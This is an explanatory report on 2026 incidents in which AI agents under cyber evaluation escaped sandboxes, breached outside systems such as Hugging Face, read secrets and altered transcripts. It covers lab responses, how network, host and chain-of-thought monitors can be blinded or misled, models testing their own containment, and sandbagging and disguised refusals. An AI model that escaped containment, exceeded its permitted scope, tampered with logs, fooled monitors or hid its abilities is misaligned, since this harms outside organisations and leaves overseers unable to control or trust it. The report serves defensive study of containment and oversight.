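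Because the accounts belonged to the store rather than to any one agent, responders still had to work out which test was behind the requests. The timing may also have slowed them. July 19 was a Sunday, and 12:03 UTC is about five in the morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The other two alerts also came at a weekend. OpenAI doesn't name this as a cause of the delay, but agents work at all hours, so a lab always needs people available who can stop a run.

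Things the agents had built remained after the runs ended. Early on July 20, responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages. They also blocked ExploitGym so that nobody could start it again.

### How AISI stopped its runs within an hour

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code it had proposed to a public software project. AISI declared a security incident and turned off internal access to its most capable models. Within about an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

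The people who judged the alert knew the test and what it allowed, and AISI shut down everything related before it understood what had happened. Both practices are worth copying. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans and expert reading.

The comparison with OpenAI is a little unfair, because AISI had one small evaluation to stop and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. AISI was also slower to notice the problem than to contain it. The agents' unsanctioned actions began on July 25, so some went unseen for up to three days. General security monitoring raised the alert when the agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. An ordinary connection to GitHub might not have stood out, since the test allowed internet access. AISI now plans to monitor evaluations as they run, with tools that can flag or block actions outside the test's scope.

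### What each kind of monitoring sees

Network monitoring records which machines exchange data, when and how much. It can catch a port sweep or a Tor connection regardless of what the model writes in its reasoning. But it usually can't read encrypted traffic, and it reveals little about why machines are communicating. The July message board consisted of requests to a package store that the agents had permission to contact, so it could have looked like heavy use of an approved service in the network records.

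Host monitoring runs on a machine and records events such as programs starting, files opening and users gaining new rights. It is well suited to detecting an agent breaking out of its container, and OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded it. But an intruder who gains administrator rights may be able to switch it off. On July 19, agents read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. A lab should therefore send these records straight to a separate system, where no account on the monitored machine can alter them.

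In chain-of-thought monitoring, another model reads an agent's written reasoning along with its actions. This can reveal what the agent is trying to do, sometimes before it acts. It works only if the reasoning reflects the agent's plans reasonably well. Training that rewards or punishes the written reasoning could teach the agent to hide its plans, so labs try to avoid it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the chain of thought.

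These methods mostly raise an alarm after the model has acted, whereas real-time blocking checks each action before it runs. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic modified the version it uses during training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

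Before the summer, both companies monitored least where the risk was high. OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitoring mainly on its staff's coding agents rather than on research runs. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI reports that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began at 04:38 on July 11, so the page would have come before 04:38 on July 10. By then agents had regained internet access and two had broken out of their containers, but nobody had yet posted the Hugging Face tokens that made the attack possible.

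The claim is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly that their actions were out of scope. But OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour with the benefit of hindsight, and it gives no false-alarm rate. That rate matters because a monitor that pages staff about every odd run would also have caught this one. The June 27 alert also showed that paging staff does not stop anything by itself.

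OpenAI's new procedure addresses that weakness more directly. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people on call are allowed to end the experiment immediately. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

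In June, responders could still let the run continue after confirming that agents were misusing the package store. The new rule would require responders to pause runs once they confirmed a severe alert. If the rule had applied to the July 19 alert, and staff had received a page immediately, they would have paused the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets.

Half an hour is still a long time, because agents needed less than that to steal and share Hugging Face's production credentials. The rule also depends on someone answering the page. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation automatically if nobody does, and on tools that can halt all runs of a given test or type of agent at once. It is also writing down who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart.

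### Monitors tested on past incidents

Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins its models carried out in Irregular's test environment. The results in the table come from Anthropic's September assessment and cover the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New real-time blocking | Caught reliably; no rate given | Caught reliably; no rate given | Caught reliably; no rate given |
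| Cyber classifiers from released products | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Permission classifier from Claude Code | 66% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor, with the model's reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions during the attack flagged | Incident flagged |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | About 50% flagged | Not reported | Actions and results not flagged |

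Real-time blocking worked, which is encouraging but not surprising, since Anthropic built the classifier after the incidents to detect this kind of behaviour. The test shows less about how the classifier would handle an escape that nobody had thought of.

Anthropic's ordinary cyber classifiers would have stopped all three runs, but would also have prevented the tests themselves. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Even when applied only to the models' actions, they flagged many turns from before any model had reached the internet. A monitor for cyber evaluations has to distinguish permitted hacking from forbidden hacking, so Anthropic wants to give it the scope of each exercise.

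The permission classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, denies a single action and lets the agent continue. In a few replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a denial. Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action, which the classifier usually denied too. The new classifier ends the whole task, so the model doesn't get another attempt. The rate for the internal research model may be low because its run looked like a normal exercise, which Anthropic had instructed the classifier to allow.

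The offline monitor is the most worrying case. It consists of Claude Opus 4.8, instructed to spot sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour, followed by a second filter. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and on that basis the monitor classified the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the monitor's input, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

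In another experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each command from the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such evidence in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. A monitor that reads the whole run from the model's point of view may therefore make the same mistakes.

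Removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, because it would have hidden the internal research model's attack. The monitor caught that incident only when the model noticed the harm it was doing and wrote about it. The harm was hard to see from the commands and results alone. A lab could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm, but this would produce more false alarms. Anthropic has so far added another offline classifier aimed at incidents like these, and it plans to make the original monitor harder to mislead.

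### Searching old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its past runs on July 23. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations that day after finding signs of internet access, and it identified three incidents the next day. To work quickly, it had AI agents search for runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, which produced about 141,000 transcripts to scan.

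The search missed a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR's outside investigation, before the investigators started work. They contained the fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, logs from subordinate agents and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass selected the 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

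The seven runs in those incidents were about one in 69 million of the transcripts. When real cases are that rare, even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms. If the second pass had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the 9.2 million, people would have had to check about 9,200 transcripts to find seven real cases.

Finding the known incidents again is a useful check, but it can't show how many unknown ones the search missed. The first pass looked for internet access, so it was poorly suited to finding a model that broke into another internal system without going online. The stated threshold also excluded milder cases, such as those Anthropic disclosed in October.

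OpenAI used a similar review to look for trends in the reasoning and actions from millions of past runs. It found that probing of infrastructure outside the task had increased during one of the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack. Each instance might have looked minor to someone on call, but if OpenAI had measured the increase during training, it could have had a warning before it gave the model a hacking test.

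### Telling the victims and the public

The time from harm to discovery varied much more than the time from discovery to disclosure.

| Incident | Harm began | Tester identified it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | July 21 |
| AISI's evaluation | July 25 | July 28 | August 4 |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April at the earliest | July 24 | July 30 |
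| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | September 9 |

The April date comes from Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27, three days after identifying the first three incidents. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic could reach had noticed anything, so a lab can't count on victims to alert it.

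Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, but that alone didn't lead OpenAI to its own agents. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The stolen credentials revealed the connection between OpenAI's agents and the attack only three days later. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the agents' outside storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store.

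Disclosing an incident quickly can make the report less accurate. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims in July about what its models believed, because it was relying on what the models had written. It says it made this mistake partly because it wanted to publish quickly. A lab could avoid this by reporting early what happened and whom it affected, and discussing the model's motives only after testing them.

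### Investigators from outside

The outside study of the Hugging Face attack shows how much access a company can give investigators and how much control it can keep. Wijk and colleagues, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two because OpenAI invited them back twice to examine more data. They revised their report substantially each time, so it would have been weaker if they had stopped on schedule.

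OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions, but not how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how OpenAI had handled the incident. The study therefore did not cover the missed alerts, and the public account of them comes from OpenAI.

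The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its model for the analysis, worth an estimated $400,000. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the scope and terms of their work. Wijk and colleagues report that, apart from redactions they point out in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One of those redactions concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

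OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board, and the investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, so they had to request each dataset. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that sent each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board.

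Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the changes they found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing which logs each refers to. Either way, investigators need at least one record that agents can't reach, such as network logs on a separate system.

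Nobody could have read all this material in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words. The investigators therefore relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. These agents made errors that took some time to notice. They also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, a weakness similar to one Anthropic later found in its own monitor.

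The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to summarise the evidence, even though it was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them but aren't confident they would have noticed. A model from another company would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to let it read confidential transcripts.

The strongest objection to such arrangements is that a company can limit the questions, the dates and the published evidence, and still benefit from having invited outsiders in. US air-crash investigators, by comparison, work for a federal agency that can demand evidence. The study still has some value. It concluded that agents were mainly trying to understand the grader, which differed from OpenAI's first explanation, and OpenAI allowed that conclusion to be published. But because a company can set such limits, a subject's absence from an outside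 study is no evidence that the company handled it well.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on October 23 alongside an independent report from AISI. AISI had run the test and Anthropic had built the model behind most of the harmful actions, so each had reason to look closely at the other's part. AISI had also said in August that it intended to have METR conduct an outside review.

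METR has a separate agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, and it allows employees to share confidential information. These terms are broader than those at OpenAI. Anthropic announced the agreement on September 9, with an initial term of eight weeks and an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December.

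The terms varied widely in METR's other recent work on Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had much greater access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. Deeper access can therefore lead to better-informed conclusions while leaving the public with less of the evidence needed to check them.

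## Using the model to look for flaws in its own containment

Labs can also search for weak boundaries before an incident exposes them. Since developing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has used its models to probe the sandboxes where it trains and tests them. OpenAI used its models to probe its research environment after the July 2026 break-in. This is a form of red teaming, which means attacking one's own systems, with permission, to find weaknesses, except that here the attacker is the model the systems have to contain.

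### What Anthropic and OpenAI have announced

In its April 2026 risk assessment for Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted that its sandboxes were sometimes misconfigured in ways that could let a model this capable escape. Because Anthropic was increasingly using Mythos Preview to look for these flaws, it expected the model to be "somewhat likely to fail" if it tried to break out. This assumed that the model was not deliberately withholding flaws it found, and even then it leaves a real chance that the model would escape.

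By the end of August, Anthropic was also telling unreleased models to try to escape its virtualisation stack, the software that creates its virtual machines and keeps them apart. The company asks outside evaluators to do something similar with their own sandboxes before they test an unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards.

OpenAI announced in August that it was developing tools that use its models to regularly test the software components, supporting services and configuration of its research environments. The first assessments went through its existing security and red-team processes, and OpenAI wants to move towards continuous attacks by agents that need less direction. The aim is to check what it calls critical security invariants, properties that should hold whatever else changes. For example, a high-risk sandbox should never be able to reach the internet.

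Some results have since come out. For example, OpenAI's agents found routes to the internet through the company's supporting services, and its models found flaws in JFrog's package store.

### From review to retest

The work has five stages. Anthropic's advice to evaluators covers the first three. The rest of the table is based on how the two companies describe their internal work and on ordinary security practice.

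| Stage | What the model does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Reads the sandbox's configuration without attacking anything | Supply the configuration and judge the findings |
| Attempt | Tries to escape, without internet access | Watch closely, ready to stop the run |
| Report | Stops if it gets out, and explains how | Reproduce the escape and judge how serious it is |
| Repair | May propose a fix | Change the configuration, install or request a patch, or remove the faulty service |
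| Retest | Tries the old route and looks for new ones | Decide whether the sandbox is fit to use |

The review is safe and takes little effort, and it should catch simple mistakes such as a default password or an unnecessary privilege. But it produces only suspected flaws, and someone has to check which are real. Having the model try to escape can settle some of them. A successful escape proves that the flaw it used is real, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a suspected flaw is not.

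Anthropic would ideally have the attempt happen inside a second sandbox, which holds the model if it escapes the first. The outer sandbox should be a different kind, since the same attack could defeat two containers that share a kernel. The rule against internet access also matters. In Anthropic's earlier escape test, Mythos Preview had to reach the outside world to report its success, but a model can just as well write to a file that its supervisors read.

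Anthropic advises evaluators to test containment at length before they begin, because an evaluation may consist of hundreds or thousands of runs. Suppose a way out works in one run in 1,000. Ten trial runs would have about a 1% chance of finding it (1 − 0.999^10), while an evaluation of 1,000 runs would have about a 63% chance of hitting it. The tester would need roughly 3,000 trial runs for a 95% chance of finding it first. The tester's real odds should be better, because a model told to escape will try harder than one working on something else.

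Close supervision is hard to sustain over so many runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of the agent's requests for permission, and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Supervisors who had to approve every command in a long escape attempt would probably become less attentive too. It seems better to let the outer sandbox contain routine actions and have supervisors watch for signs that the model has got out.

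Retesting has to include new attacks as well as the one that worked last time. Dinaburg's agent found a different way out after each update to the host, so a retest that only repeated the previous attack would have missed it. Anthropic also runs automatic tests when someone changes its infrastructure code. For example, a test checks that two machines can't exchange traffic if they aren't supposed to. Such tests are quick and don't depend on a model's judgement, but they cover only the rules that somebody thought to write down.

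### How the task differs from a cyber evaluation

In a containment test, the model is allowed to try to break out of its sandbox, whereas in an ordinary cyber evaluation it must stay inside and attack a target there. Everything beyond the sandbox is still off limits, so the instructions have to state exactly where the model must stop.

A containment test also differs from a benchmark such as SandboxEscapeBench, where every scenario has a known way out, because nobody knows whether the sandbox being tested can be escaped. The better the sandbox, the more likely the task is to be impossible, and agents with impossible tasks caused much of the trouble in 2026. Evaluators can't follow Anthropic's rule that they should confirm a task can be solved, so the model needs to be able to report that it found nothing and end the run without a penalty. Rewarding only successful escapes would train or select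 for the persistence that makes containment difficult.

### Flaws found in widely used software

Most of the public evidence that models are good at this work comes from their use on other organisations' software. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their own products. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

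Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had reported in March, in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

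Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws and publishes a running count (Anthropic, 2026). By November 2, its models had produced 37,966 candidates, which are distinct crashes or suspected flaws counted before anyone checks them. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

That rate is high, but it may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates. Anthropic prioritizes the candidates that look most serious, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. The confirmed flaws also include some that others had already reported, and some that the software's maintainers are unlikely to fix because attackers can't normally reach the affected code.

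The models' severity ratings are less reliable. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings in September for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, but the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. A lab that used Claude's ratings to decide what to repair first would probably treat too many flaws as urgent.

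The available figures for OpenAI and Google are older and hard to compare with Anthropic's. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its Aardvark agent had found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test projects. Google's Big Sleep agent had reported its first 20 flaws by August 2025, and in October Google announced that another agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. There appears to be no public total for OpenAI's newer programme, Daybreak.

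### A clear gain in exploitation, an unclear one in discovery

To escape through an unknown flaw, a model has to find the flaw and then build an attack that exploits it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined these two skills separately. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

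Epoch AI had no comparable benchmark for flaw discovery that still challenged the best models, so it looked at the high and critical flaws published by 21 organisations. The number of these flaws exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and OpenAI was also paying for searches. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

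The results for curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, support this doubt. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in it, but only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the AI tools the project had used before. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, although Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and judged severity better. Its skill at exploitation helps it rule out false alarms, because a working attack shows that a suspected flaw is real.

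A lab could use this difference to divide the work. Older and cheaper models may be good enough to review large amounts of code and configuration, which would leave the newest model more time for escape attempts. The newest model still has to make those attempts because it is clearly better at exploitation than earlier models, and it might escape a sandbox that held its predecessor.

### Isolation software and the labs' own sandboxes

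Only a few of the published findings concern software that keeps a model contained. Anthropic's November list has fewer than 100 entries with a CVE number, the standard public label for a known flaw, and four of them are clearly relevant:

| Software | Kind of weakness | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines | A virtual machine can cause writes outside the permitted memory on the host | High |
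| runc, which starts containers | A container image can write to the host's files | Medium |
| Linux kernel (two flaws) | A user can gain greater rights on the same machine | High |

The list shows that Claude models can find real flaws in the kinds of component a lab's sandbox depends on, but not that a model could turn any of those flaws into a reliable escape. Anthropic doesn't say whether its own sandboxes ran the affected versions. It says that the open-source projects it searches support much of its own infrastructure, and it has promised to scan every open-source package it adopts in future. That is the most direct published link between Project Glasswing and Anthropic's own defences.

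Neither company has published comparable figures for its own containment or monitoring. Anthropic has not said how many escape attempts it has ordered, how many succeeded or how long the repairs took. OpenAI has described examples but given no totals. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either lab's sandboxes are becoming harder to escape. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring early in 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. Anthropic left its description of the monitoring system's specific weaknesses out of the public report.

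It is sensible for a lab to keep an open flaw secret, but it can still publish a record of the flaw that doesn't reveal it. For Project Glasswing, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the details. It publishes the details once the disclosure period has ended, so that anyone can check that they match the hash. A lab could keep a similar public ledger for its own sandboxes and add the number of flaws repaired and the time each repair took.

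Outsiders check such records. Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws when its ledger listed only 202 as fixed. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that almost none of the dangerous flaws had been patched and that Anthropic answered questions about details with "trust us". That complaint applies even more strongly to the labs' own sandboxes, which have no ledger.

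### Why labs use the model as a tester

A containment test means little if the tester is less skilled at hacking than the model that will occupy the sandbox. Skilled people are scarce, and a lab can't be sure they would find the flaws its newest model would find. Testing with the model itself removes most of that uncertainty about skill, and repeating the test as training continues keeps it up to date.

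OpenAI made a broader version of this argument when it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports its claim that such models could find weaknesses before attackers do, show how flaws combine and help fix them at machine speed. The claim about repair speed is the weakest of the three, but there is good evidence for the first two. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both saw Mythos Preview combine minor bugs into a serious attack, which a person who reviews bugs one at a time may miss.

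Models can also examine more of a system than a human team could. Anthropic's experience with its products suggests starting with the components a lab wrote itself. Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, gVisor and the Linux system-call filter were all dependable, but a proxy it had written itself failed. The proxy checked only where traffic was going, and Anthropic's own address was on the approved list. An outsider showed that hidden instructions in a file could therefore make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account.

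A search for programming errors could easily miss this, because the proxy did what its designers intended. The reviewer has to ask what someone could do with each permitted connection. A lab should also review third-party software as well as its own code, because agents and researchers have broken out of standard virtual machines since then. A small security team would have to choose between the two, but a model can review both.

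The greatest advantage of using the model may be that it can repeat the search at the start of each evaluation. Models came across the internet connection that Anthropic and Irregular overlooked for months, even though the models weren't looking for it. A model told to look for a way out each time would probably have found it quickly.

OpenAI's rebuild of its package store is a similar case, since an agent was back on the internet within two days. If OpenAI had first spent two days having the same model attack the rebuilt store under supervision, it would have had a good chance of finding the flaw. That chance would have depended on the effort put into the test, which might have used far fewer agents than the evaluations did.

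### Repairs take longer than searches

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. The figures for open-source software show how far repairs can fall behind. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied them from the page at the time.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
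| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, from about 6% to 12%, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to the 90 days that maintainers conventionally have before a flaw becomes public. By November, that period had long passed for the first 1,596 reports. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, about 60% of the reports would still have been open.

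Some of the backlog may not need fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and it warns that these may include false alarms. Maintainers may also have fixed some flaws without Anthropic noticing. Still, Anthropic says human checking limits how many flaws it can report, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down. Serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average, presumably not counting those still unpatched.

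A lab should be able to repair its own code and configuration much faster than outside software, where the proper fix has to come from the software's maker and helps only once the lab installs it. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to companies fixing their own code.

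A lab can stop using a sandbox until it has closed a known escape route, whereas the maintainers of an open-source library cannot switch off every flawed copy at once. How quickly the lab has to make repairs therefore depends on how much delay to its research it will accept. If a model keeps finding new escape routes, that delay could be long, and a lab under commercial pressure will be tempted to decide that the remaining flaws are too minor to matter.

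The staff who fix the flaws also have other work. At the Black Hat conference in August, an OpenAI speaker said that "numerous teams are dropping everything" to improve how the company detects and prevents such incidents, and that it had slowed its research (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). A company can do that in an emergency, but continuous testing produces findings every week. A lab that tests continuously needs permanent staff to check the findings and fix the flaws, and it may do better to search only as fast as they can work.

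Until a flaw is fixed, any record of it also describes a way for the model to escape. Anthropic had a similar problem in February, after a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that led it to steal cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Staff shared the prompt on the company's internal chat, and then someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read the chat. Staff added a distinctive marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A list of unfixed sandbox flaws needs stronger protection than a marker. The lab should keep the list where no agent can read it, and keep transcripts of successful escapes out of the training data for later models.

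## How far a model's report on its own containment can be trusted

When a model searches its own sandbox and reports a way out, an engineer can check the report without trusting the model, by trying the route in a copy of the sandbox. When outside security firms reviewed flaws that Claude models had reported in open-source software, they confirmed 94.2% of them. The engineer loses some time checking false reports, but any route that works is useful to know about, whatever the model's motives for reporting it.

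When the model reports that it found no flaws in its sandbox, the engineer has no finding to reproduce. The model could give the same report if the sandbox were secure, if it searched with too little effort or skill, if it missed flaws that its reviewers would also miss, if it held back on purpose, or if the sandbox it searched differed from the one in daily use.

### What 1,000 failed escapes show

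Suppose a model makes 1,000 independent attempts to escape and none succeeds. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)^1,000. The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

- (1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003

The escape rate could therefore still be about 0.3%, or about 30 escapes in 10,000 runs. This upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of attempts. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. Lowering the limit to one escape in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 clean attempts.

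The true rate may be zero, since 0.3% is only an upper limit. But a sandbox that isn't good enough would also usually pass a test of this size. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, all 1,000 attempts in the test will fail about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000), but an evaluation of 10,000 runs would probably include at least one escape.

The calculation also assumes that the lab notices every escape. When a medical trial finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If a model reported only half of its escapes and nothing else revealed the rest, the limit would double to about 0.6%, or 60 escapes in 10,000 runs. If it reported none, the clean result would set no limit. The lab can rely less on the model's reports by keeping its own records outside the sandbox, though these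 can't reveal a flaw that the model noticed but didn't exploit.

The length of each attempt matters too. The runs in which Claude models broke into real organisations lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a limit based on one-hour attempts would not have applied to them. A more capable checkpoint or a changed configuration also needs a new test.

### Why the attempts aren't independent

A thousand copies of one model with the same instructions may keep trying the same few ideas. If they amount to only 50 distinct searches, the limit rises from 0.3% to about 5.8% (1 − 0.05^(1/50)). Running more copies would then add little, and the lab would learn more by varying the instructions, starting permissions and model.

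Sharing also makes the forecast for later runs unreliable, because 30 escapes in 10,000 is the expected number only if every agent has to find its own way out. OpenAI's agents did not have to in July, because they shared discoveries on the message board that Wijk and colleagues studied. Once one agent posts a working route, any agent that reads the post can use it. If escape routes are rare, there will then probably be either no escapes or hundreds, so the average is a poor forecast. The lab needs to know the chance of a first escape and how many agents could learn the route.

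Testing agents separately also can't show what they could achieve as a group. A lab that runs many agents at once should test them together too, with the same shared services they will have in the real evaluation but no internet connection.

### Too little effort, and blind spots in common

When GPT-5.2 failed in the SandboxEscapeBench tests, it had usually given up with tokens left. A lab that saw only the failures might have concluded that the sandbox had stopped it. Giving the model more room to think may help only a little. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found only a weak positive relationship between reasoning effort and how often models exploited loopholes in their tasks, and the strength of that relationship differed substantially between models.

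A model may also refuse a task without saying so. In research from February 2025, Anthropic found that Claude models sometimes claimed to lack the ability to do a harmful version of a task they could otherwise do, instead of refusing it. An attempt to break out of a sandbox looks harmful, so "I found no way out" could be a disguised refusal. The lab can check by repeating the test with a version of the model trained to refuse less. Anthropic did this in a related test of whether Mythos Preview could carry out a secret side task, and the version trained to refuse less did no better.

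Mowshowitz thinks a lab would probably catch conscious underperformance over time, but he is less confident about underperformance caused by a lack of motivation. He believes this already happens to some extent, though not enough to be a serious problem yet.

Models can also have blind spots, which more effort doesn't remove. If models from one family helped to configure a sandbox, searched it for flaws and then reviewed the search, a kind of flaw that the whole family overlooks could pass all three stages. Anthropic's April risk update for Mythos Preview describes a test of its training monitor on known examples of reward hacking. The monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe. The examples it did not catch reliably included one in which a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grading model accepted it. A reviewing model could accept a confident report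 that a sandbox is sound in the same way. Anthropic's offline monitor similarly accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the model's surroundings were simulated.

A lab could instead use another company's model as the checker, an approach researchers have partly tested. When Lynch and colleagues asked models to report on a Claude model's refusals, other companies' models gave far fewer false answers than Claude models did. That experiment tested honesty but not skill at finding flaws. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public code, so they may miss some of the same flaws. The lab would also have to show a competitor's model how its sandbox works.

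### Deliberate underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people could detect sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. One team trained five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make them look suspicious. A second team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers.

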